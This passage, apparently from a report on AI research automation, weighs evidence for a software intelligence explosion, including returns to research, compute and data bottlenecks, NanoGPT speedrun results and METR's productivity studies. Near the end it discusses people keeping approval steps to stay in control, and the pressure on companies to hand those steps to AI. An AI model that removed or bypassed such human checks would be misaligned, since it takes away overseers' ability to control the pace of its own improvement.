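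Thorstad argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough evidence to overcome these doubts. Chalmers relied on Turing, who worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Bostrom assumed that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, and inferred that each unit of improvement gets easier as machines improve. Thorstad replies that effort had risen enormously.

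That correction does less damage to Bostrom than Thorstad suggests. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so the number added each year grew about two-millionfold, while research effort grew 18-fold. Each percentage gain became harder, but each added transistor became far easier, and Bostrom's formula uses the difficulty per unit added. Thorstad's better reply is that transistors are not intelligence, so Bostrom can't use the history of transistor counts as evidence about intelligence.

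Early in his paper, Thorstad writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but he concludes only that nobody should yet place substantial confidence in the hypothesis. His evidence supports this weaker claim, since it shows that research gets harder, but not that the difficulty would increase faster than an AI workforce could grow.

### How research can get harder and still speed up

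Moore's law shows that research productivity can fall even when the return to research is well above 1. From 1971 to 2014, research productivity fell 18-fold. Research effort doubled about four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort gave about 5 doublings of transistors. A return above 1 would make progress accelerate if the technology did the research itself. But people had to do most of the chip research, and doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers, so progress did not accelerate.

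For the economy as a whole, research effort has grown faster than output per person, so the return is below 1. Either result is therefore possible when research productivity falls, and the result for AI depends on how fast it falls.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy model to compare two rates at which improvements could become harder to find. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the model, and one and a half times as many in the other.

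| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months taken | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. When the number of papers triples, the return is about 0.6 and progress slows. When the number rises by half, the return is about 1.7, and each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into eight months.

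### Estimates for software

Forethought estimates the return to software research by dividing past growth in efficiency by growth in the number of human researchers. A study of many types of algorithm found a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year on large problems. US programming jobs and computer science degrees, used as a proxy for the number of researchers, grew by about 7 per cent a year, so the return for algorithms in general is roughly 28/7, or 4.

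The other figures in the table come from Epoch AI. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Epoch researchers Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, surveys the methods. The last column is calculated from the return r. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI workforce is twice as large, so the time per doubling is multiplied by 2^(1/r)/2.

| Field | Return to research | Change in time per doubling if AI did the research |
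|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | 18% shorter (from 19% longer to 33% shorter) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 | 39% shorter |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | about 41% shorter |

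Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is weak evidence against the view that improvements must become harder to find faster than AI can find them. Computer vision is the only field for which Forethought gives a range, and that range includes 1. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, which would be misleading if their average quality had changed. The vision estimate also concerns the cost of training a system, whereas the toy model depends on the cost of running one. Most of the fields have little to do with language models, for which Forethought reports only that a preliminary analysis by Epoch gave an estimate at least as high as the one for computer vision.

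Forethought then raises its best guess to between 1 and 4. Combining better training methods with better ways of using a trained model might double the return, and new abilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. But researchers made this progress while their supply of computing power was growing, so Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed supply. These adjustments are judgements, and they affect the result as much as the measurements do. The final range is centred on 1 in proportional terms, so it doesn't favour either outcome.

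### A race to train the same model

Contests on a fixed problem give more direct evidence. In the NanoGPT speedrun, anyone can submit a faster way to train a small language model to a set standard on eight graphics processors. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the training time fell from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half, a 31-fold improvement.

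Most of the gain came from fairly simple changes. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ones made it about 1.5 times faster again. Ideas imported from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3, and new inventions a factor of 1.6. Inventions became more common as the contest went on. Only one of the first 20 records used a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. That early invention was Muon, a method of adjusting a model during training that AI companies have since used in much larger models.

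AI systems shared credit with human partners for four records. None of the AI systems' ideas was deep, although one system found that the code had not been applying a setting for months. METR cautioned that these contributions looked much like recent human ones, and four examples are too few to show that AI has shallower ideas.

In a later study, METR (2026) estimated the human labour behind each record. A 1 per cent gain cost about $200 early in the contest and about $2,500 after record 19. This jump overstates how much harder improvements became to find, because early contestants borrowed ideas that other people had spent years developing. After record 19, each 1 per cent gain consistently took about 16 hours of work, even as training became more than twice as fast, which taken literally means there were no diminishing returns.

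The labour figures are rough, however. METR asked an AI model to estimate from the code how many hours each record took, and interviewed two leading contestants about six of them. For those six, the AI model's total was 37 per cent lower than the contestants' total. METR also doubts that the labour required would stay constant over a wider range. A single doubling is too short a test, especially since the contestants said that the remaining ideas were getting scarcer while their tools and intuition improved.

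METR then let AI agents work alone, starting from record 78 and spending up to $10,000 on each run. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, roughly what people achieve with one or two contributions. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The newer models kept finding ways to speed up training as spending rose, but each further gain cost more than the last. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of their ideas but described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs".

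Other results are better for AI. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents made about 10,000 training runs on a version of the contest that limits which parts of the code they can change. The goal is to use as few training steps as possible, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930, beating the human mark of 2,990. In a separate comparison by Prime Intellect, the agents started from 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent of the gap and Claude Fable 5 closed 82 per cent. The comparison shows how much further a stronger model can get on the same problem, although catching up with people is easier than overtaking them.

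### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for this pattern. Possible improvements are like apples on a tree, and people can reach all of them if they spend long enough. An AI agent picks faster but can reach only the lower branches. If the agent can reach a share s of the apples, the share still on the tree is

s·e^(−px − qy) + (1 − s)·e^(−px),

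where x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and p and q are how fast each finds apples per dollar. More spending on agents shrinks only the first term. If s is 40 per cent, agents working alone will always leave at least 60 per cent of the apples, whatever the budget.

In the model, running an agent twice does not give twice the progress, because the first run finds most of the improvements the second could have found. Cunningham (2026) notes in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Companies should therefore spend on agents until the return on that spending falls to the return on human work, then go back to spending on people. Each new generation of AI brings a burst of progress, then the pace falls back to what people can manage.

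These bursts could still add up to an explosion, because some of the improvements agents find are to AI itself, and these make the next agent more capable. If each gain in capability puts enough new improvements within reach to make the next gain 0.8 times as large, the total gain levels off at five times the first. If the next gain is 1.2 times as large, growth accelerates until improvements become scarce. Cunningham and Shetty do not know which case is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how many fairly easy improvements remain just beyond the agents' reach.

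The model also exposes a weakness in estimates based on human researchers, because a return of 1.4 for people is a poor guide to agents that can make only some of the improvements people make. The figure becomes more relevant once AI can make all of them. Until then, agents may hit diminishing returns much sooner than the human record suggests.

### An explosion refuted, delayed or capped?

Diminishing returns almost certainly cap how far software can improve on a given set of chips. Forethought accepts that the return on further research must fall to zero at the physical limits. But the cap could be very high. The first AI systems able to do all AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible.

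Diminishing returns can also delay an explosion, and the apple-picking model describes how they may be doing so now. Whether they could prevent one is uncertain, because the best estimates of the return for software fall on both sides of 1. The historical evidence is enough to reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it does not show that an explosion is impossible or even unlikely.

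Progress could still be fast with a return below 1. Suppose AI takes over research when software efficiency is doubling every month. With a return of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in ten months. With a return of 3, the doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the process would reach its limits within three months. People would have very little time to adjust in either case.

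## Could computing power, data or time halt the loop?

AI research needs chips for experiments, data for models to learn from, and time for training runs. Even if AI supplied enormous amounts of research labour, progress might still depend on whichever of these was scarcest. A shortage could stop the acceleration, leaving progress at a steady or falling rate. It could also slow the acceleration without ending it, or only affect which abilities improve first.

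Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, is the simplest way to calculate the effect of a bottleneck. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster. That work now takes 0.9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project takes 10.9 days and is about 9 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would save less than one more day.

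The law assumes that every project needs the same steps in the same amounts. Researchers can sometimes change the mix of steps, for instance by thinking longer and running fewer experiments. Much of the dispute about computing power is over how far they can do this.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own algorithms without additional hardware. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls the need for computing power one of the strongest objections to this idea. Finding better algorithms requires experiments, which need chips, so beyond some point extra researchers may have nothing to test their ideas on.

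Whether this happens depends on whether researchers and computing power are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can largely make up for less of the other, like gas and electricity for heating a house. They are complements if each is useful mainly with the other, like bicycle frames and wheels. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. When σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions.

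The table uses the standard formula to show what happens if the number of AI researchers grows while computing power for experiments stays the same. It assumes the two inputs count equally at the start.

| Increase in AI researchers | Research effort if σ = 2.58 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold | No change |
| 100-fold | 35-fold | 10-fold | 1.98-fold | No change |
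| 10,000-fold | about 3,200-fold | 100-fold | just under 2-fold | No change |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ in two ways from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers.

Their first version counts raw computing power. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of research costs. Buyers do this when the cheaper input can replace the more expensive one, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew faster than computing became cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments,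 which suggests that researchers could not do without them. This version's estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The answer depends on the choice between the two versions. If σ is above 1, acceleration depends on whether the return to research is above 1, as described earlier. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, as in the last two columns of the table, and progress could accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

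The middle case, σ = 1, also makes an explosion less likely, because the return to research must then be multiplied by labour's share of research effort. Whitfill and Epoch's Anson Ho put computing's share at leading AI companies at about two-thirds, which leaves about a third for labour. That would lower the central estimate for computer vision from 1.4 to about 0.5.

Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is strong evidence. They had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, when the importance of that number is what they wanted to measure. If the number really was constant, and researchers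 could not do without more experiments, algorithmic progress should have slowed down. Published estimates show no slowdown, so either companies ran more large experiments or they learned enough from smaller ones.

The first version has a different weakness. It assumes that a given amount of computing power stays equally useful to researchers as the best models grow. But an experiment that was informative about GPT-2 may reveal little about a model trained with a million times more computation.

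Davidson accepts that fixed computing power would slow research. Forethought halved its estimate of the return to research to allow for this, but considers workarounds plausible. A large AI workforce could choose its experiments more carefully and test most ideas on small models. According to Whitfill and Wu, researchers who can predict frontier results from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many on the same chips. If AI is only as good at such predictions as people are, using smaller experiments does not change the conditions for an explosion. But if each generation of AI predicts better than the last, the number of useful experiments can keep growing on a fixed stock of chips.

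Ho and Whitfill think that better experiments would be more informative than further analysis of company accounts, and they propose three kinds:

- Give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find. If those with a tenth of the chips do nearly as well, thinking can replace much of the computing.
- Take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones.
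- Vary the training data and the algorithms separately, to find out how much of past progress came from each.

Assigning budgets at random would solve a basic problem with the company data, which is that companies choose their own mix of people and chips for many reasons. But these experiments would still test only modest changes, whereas an intelligence explosion might multiply the research workforce by thousands. The second kind of experiment is also expensive, because only a few companies can afford a frontier training run.

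### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

Computing power may also be necessary to benefit from a discovery. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that better algorithms have produced larger gains at large scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives as examples the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Both help only in large models, so an AI researcher with little computing power for experiments might test the next such idea and reject it.

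A key question for Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Some do, including Muon from the NanoGPT speedrun.

Past algorithmic progress can also overstate what companies could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, because some algorithms save more computing at larger scales. Suppose a new algorithm saves 10 per cent at the scale where researchers discover it, and 75 per cent at a scale a thousand times larger. If companies then build the larger models, the 75 per cent saving appears in the historical record as algorithmic progress, although they would have saved only 10 per cent without more chips.

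Davidson has changed his mind about how much scale dependence matters. In September 2026, he wrote in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* that it could "very plausibly block" a software explosion, because algorithmic progress might be only half as fast at constant training compute. By late November he thought the effect was probably small. He argued in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs do not grow enough in that time to inflate the result much.

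He illustrated this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations, then work out how many the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵, the true gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

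That correction could matter even though it looks small, because estimates of the return to research are so close to the threshold. If research effort tripled over the same year, the return would fall from 1.1 to 0.8. Davidson wants companies to publish the real figures, which would require one extra training run at the previous year's scale.

Anthropic's recent disclosures seem at first to contradict Gundlach's finding. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Our World in Data gives an estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a model can apparently compete at the frontier with a fraction of the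 computation used to train the largest models. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its rivals. Its training totals may therefore not be typical of the industry.

The two findings are compatible. A run of just under 10²⁶ operations is still enormous, so an algorithm that helps only at large scale could help there. Kaplan's statement is about the size of individual training runs, while Whitfill and Wu are concerned with the computing used for research. Kaplan largely agrees with them about research computing. He calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

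The disagreement is about the future. Another Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. Algorithms would then have to keep improving quickly at a fixed scale, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of scale dependence. Anthropic has not published the training compute of each model, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of its progress came at constant scale.

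Of the limits in this section, a shortage of experimental compute is the most likely to stop AI progress from accelerating. If research effort can grow only as fast as the supply of chips, progress would continue, but only at a rate set by that supply. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If experimental compute kept growing at that pace, AI could keep improving very quickly without its progress speeding up.

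### Running out of data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If companies have advanced mainly by finding and cleaning better human writing, they may eventually run out of it.

Patel and Han (2026) tested part of this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Over the period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so a model could benefit from the newest recipe without the newest data.

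The result supports Millidge for small models, but Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶. Small models have little capacity and benefit a lot from careful filtering, while a large model can absorb far more mediocre text. Much of the work on model design has also gone into making large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't measure. If the gains from design increase with scale, as Gundlach found, this experiment would understate them.

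Work on data may also be part of the loop. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, has pointed out that many past improvements in data are ones that automated researchers could find by testing. They could train models on different selections of text and keep whichever worked best.

Filtering can't create new text, but companies can also improve models after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o1 were almost equally good at predicting text when pretraining ended. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5, according to 机器之心. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which needs tasks and a way to score the model's answers rather than more internet text.

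Davidson accepts that data will slow an intelligence explosion, for two main reasons. Until now, companies have improved their data by extracting what people already know, for example by paying bankers to build financial models. Once AI surpasses the best people, it will have to create better examples itself. AI will also invent techniques that no human has written about. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it, and there would be none for a new technique.

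He nevertheless expects progress to keep accelerating, because each stage would be slowed by about the same proportion. Suppose successive improvements would have taken 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before.

This depends on the handicap staying constant. If it doubled at every stage, the same four steps would take 12 months each and the acceleration would disappear. That could happen if each better set of examples took AI much more computation to produce than the last. Davidson admits that AI would have to use scarce computing power for this work, so the bottleneck could shift from data to chips.

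Other researchers think the delay would be longer. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Tom Reed, formerly of the research centre GovAI, who argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn only through experience, such as judging which experiments are worth running and managing huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge has never been written down. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, companies would need months of recordings and their first attempt to use them would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI laboratories, says a shortage of human experts already limits how fast the company can work.

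Davidson argues that AI will invent a way of learning that needs much less data. He reasons that efficient learning must be possible because a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. AI companies also spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and he expects the market to "find a way". The driving example shows that such a method can exist, but not that an AI with poor data would find it quickly. Reed doubts that automated researchers will be especially good at inventing new approaches.

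As Transformer's report notes, the two sides disagree mostly about timing. Davidson thinks that AI could transform the world within months of automating its own research, whereas the sceptics' estimates range from about five years to 20 or more. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to slow an acceleration than to stop it. AI would improve first at tasks for which it can generate its own practice material, such as mathematics and programming.

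### Training runs, factories and electricity

The time it takes to train each new model is part of what Ord calls the generation time. If a training run takes three months and companies train one model after another, they get four generations a year, however quickly AI finds improvements.

Companies can shorten training runs by giving up some of the gain in capability. If algorithmic efficiency triples between two models, a company could train the second for the same three months and use the whole gain to make it more capable, or train it for six weeks and still have 1.5 times as much effective computing power as before. Faster progress in algorithms therefore allows shorter generations, and training time by itself would slow an acceleration but probably not stop it. Generations may already be fairly short. Anthropic had new internal models in August, September and November 2026, which scored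 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on its internal index, although their training may have overlapped.

New chips take longer because, although AI might design a better one in a day, people would still have to build or refit a factory to make it, which can take years. This delay would do little to slow an explosion driven by better software, which would run on chips that companies already own. It matters much more if computing power is a strong complement to research labour, because AI progress would then depend on the speed of construction until robots or better factories made building faster.

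Electricity and money could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has so far depended on growing computing power, and shortages of electricity or capital may slow that growth. If the computing power used in the largest training run grew 4.3-fold a year, it would be about 340 times greater after four years. Even if chips became four times more energy-efficient by then, a run of the same length would need about 85 times as much electricity. Few power systems could expand that quickly, and local opposition to data centres makes expansion harder.

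A slowdown in computing growth might therefore come before AI can do all of its own research. That would delay the start of any software explosion, perhaps by a long time. A slowdown that came after an explosion had begun would not stop it unless the explosion needed more chips.

### Organisations and complexity

The remaining factor that could slow the loop is the difficulty of research as a human activity. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made this argument in 2025 in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI eventually makes AI research a hundred times faster.

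Lambert argued that AI research is much messier than writing code. Researchers look through data, develop intuitions and sometimes commit to a large training run on a hunch. In his own work on Tülu 3, an openly published model, a small set of examples unexpectedly improved the model's mathematics, though they were meant to teach it to follow instructions. He called this a lucky find and doubted that AI could make such discoveries by steadily improving a score.

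He also thought that growing complexity would reduce the effect of each advance. GPT-4 was a single model, while ChatGPT later combined a model with search, memory and the ability to run code, so improving one part changed the whole less. This resembles the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each step towards understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. It amounts to a claim that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is large. Lambert gave examples to support this claim but did not measure the effect.

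His third argument was that companies need their chips for customers and for improvements they already know will work, so they would not give billions of dollars' worth of computing power to AI systems doing research. This prediction has held up less well. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research computing used for internal AI coding shows that a company will give AI many more chips once it finds the work useful. People still decide what most of that work is for, so Lambert may still be right about full autonomy.

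One commenter on the essay replied that *AI 2027* already allows for messy research. In the scenario, AI that can do all the programming makes research only about five times faster, and the commenter expected closer to three. The speedup reaches 25-fold later, when AI is better than people at the whole job, including the work on data. The reply shows that Lambert's disagreement with *AI 2027* is less about coding than about how soon AI will master the rest of the research, but it doesn't show that AI will master it.

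The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a similar argument to Lambert's in 2026, with more recent evidence. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, yet Narayanan says they deliver new versions only moderately faster and the benefits to users remain unclear. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, while people keep doing the work between tasks that is hard to formalize. If that work never gets faster, Amdahl's law limits the overall gain.

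Ordinary software companies are an imperfect guide to AI laboratories, because they depend on customers, sales staff and older systems that a laboratory can partly ignore. But laboratories also have people who choose goals, review results and approve large training runs. These steps can stop an acceleration for as long as people keep doing them at human speed. Narayanan thinks people should keep doing them, because the bottleneck helps them stay in control. A company could remove the bottleneck by letting AI make those decisions, and its competitors would then have a strong reason to do the same.

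## How much has AI already sped up AI research?

AI has already sped up research at AI companies, though people still choose the goals and approve the large training runs. The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

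Anthropic has published much larger numbers. Its engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, and its researchers estimate that they get four times as much done. All three figures could be roughly right, because code, output and progress are different things. Researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret the results, so a large gain in code can lead to a smaller gain in output. The gain in progress can be smaller still, because progress also depends on computing power and gets harder as the easy improvements run out.

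### Eight times the code

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level, according to Anthropic. Favaro and Clark warn that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

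Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, although not everyone agrees. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, so this is weaker evidence than a human check would be. Code can also work without being good enough to use. A March 2026 study in *Notes*, METR's collection of informal research, examined AI solutions that had passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified, a popular software benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

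Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so it didn't save four years of work.

Someone also has to review all this code. Favaro and Clark expect engineers to stop writing code and only review it, and they warn that review will become the bottleneck if Claude writes faster than people can read. They don't claim this has happened yet. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. People had missed all of those bugs, so Claude is a useful extra check, but the test doesn't show that people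 could stop reviewing.

As mentioned earlier, the share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal AI coding rose a hundredfold, but this measures the resources going into AI-assisted research rather than the results. Because a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less, and it can't grow a hundredfold again.

### From code to research output

Outside AI companies, much of the increase in code seems not to reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

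Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implied. In his simplest model, a researcher's output grows by

U = M^β,

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If that share was half and AI helps only with coding, output grows by the square root of 8, or about 2.8-fold.

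This formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. Kwa also tried other values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, and the answer barely changed.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in code written per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
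| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07-fold |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers respond to faster coding by spending more time on everything else. AI must then have made coding extremely fast for the total to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain per hour is enough. These two effects almost cancel out when M is 8. Near σ = 1, a change in σ alters the logarithm of output in proportion to

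(ln M)²/2 − ln M,

which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. Kwa called his note *Because 8 ≈ e²* after this coincidence.

The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 0.5 because that was roughly the median answer when he asked people for a reasonable value. The same formula gives a 1.9-fold gain with a β of 0.3 and a 4.3-fold gain with a β of 0.7.

Kwa's estimate of the gain in research output also depends on how valuable the new code is. It falls to between 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, the true increase in code per person is only about 4.4-fold and the gain in research output is about twofold. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains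 much of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, and code per person still rose between then and mid-2026, from 2.5 to eight times the old level. His central estimate is a gain of about 2.5-fold from coding agents alone, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

Research needs computing power as well as labour, so a 2.5-fold gain in researchers' output would speed up progress by a smaller factor. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If computing power stays the same, 2.5 times the labour makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes 3.5 times the labour. This helps explain why Anthropic reported in April 2026 that AI's effect on progress was "well short of" a doubling, even though its engineers were merging several times as much code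 as before.

### Timing programmers and asking them

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, with what they would have produced on the same projects without AI. The median answer was four times as much. Favaro and Clark expect the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff could do all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It considers a gain that large very unlikely.

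A randomised trial by METR gives good reason to distrust such estimates. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on tasks that were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (95 per cent confidence interval, 2 to 39 per cent), yet the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) estimated that developers who had also been in the first trial took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

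The second experiment probably underestimated the gain. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long each task took.

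METR therefore had to rely more on asking people. In its 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Because these gains were self-reported, while the earlier slowdown was found by timing people, the difference between the two results doesn't measure how much AI improved in a year. Developers' refusal to work without AI suggests that they find it useful, though the first trial showed that they can be wrong about how useful it is.

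METR made a similar criticism of Anthropic. In a February 2026 risk report, the company had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR replied that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was too small, the answers too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, the company had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration among the non-public material behind Anthropic's report.

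### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

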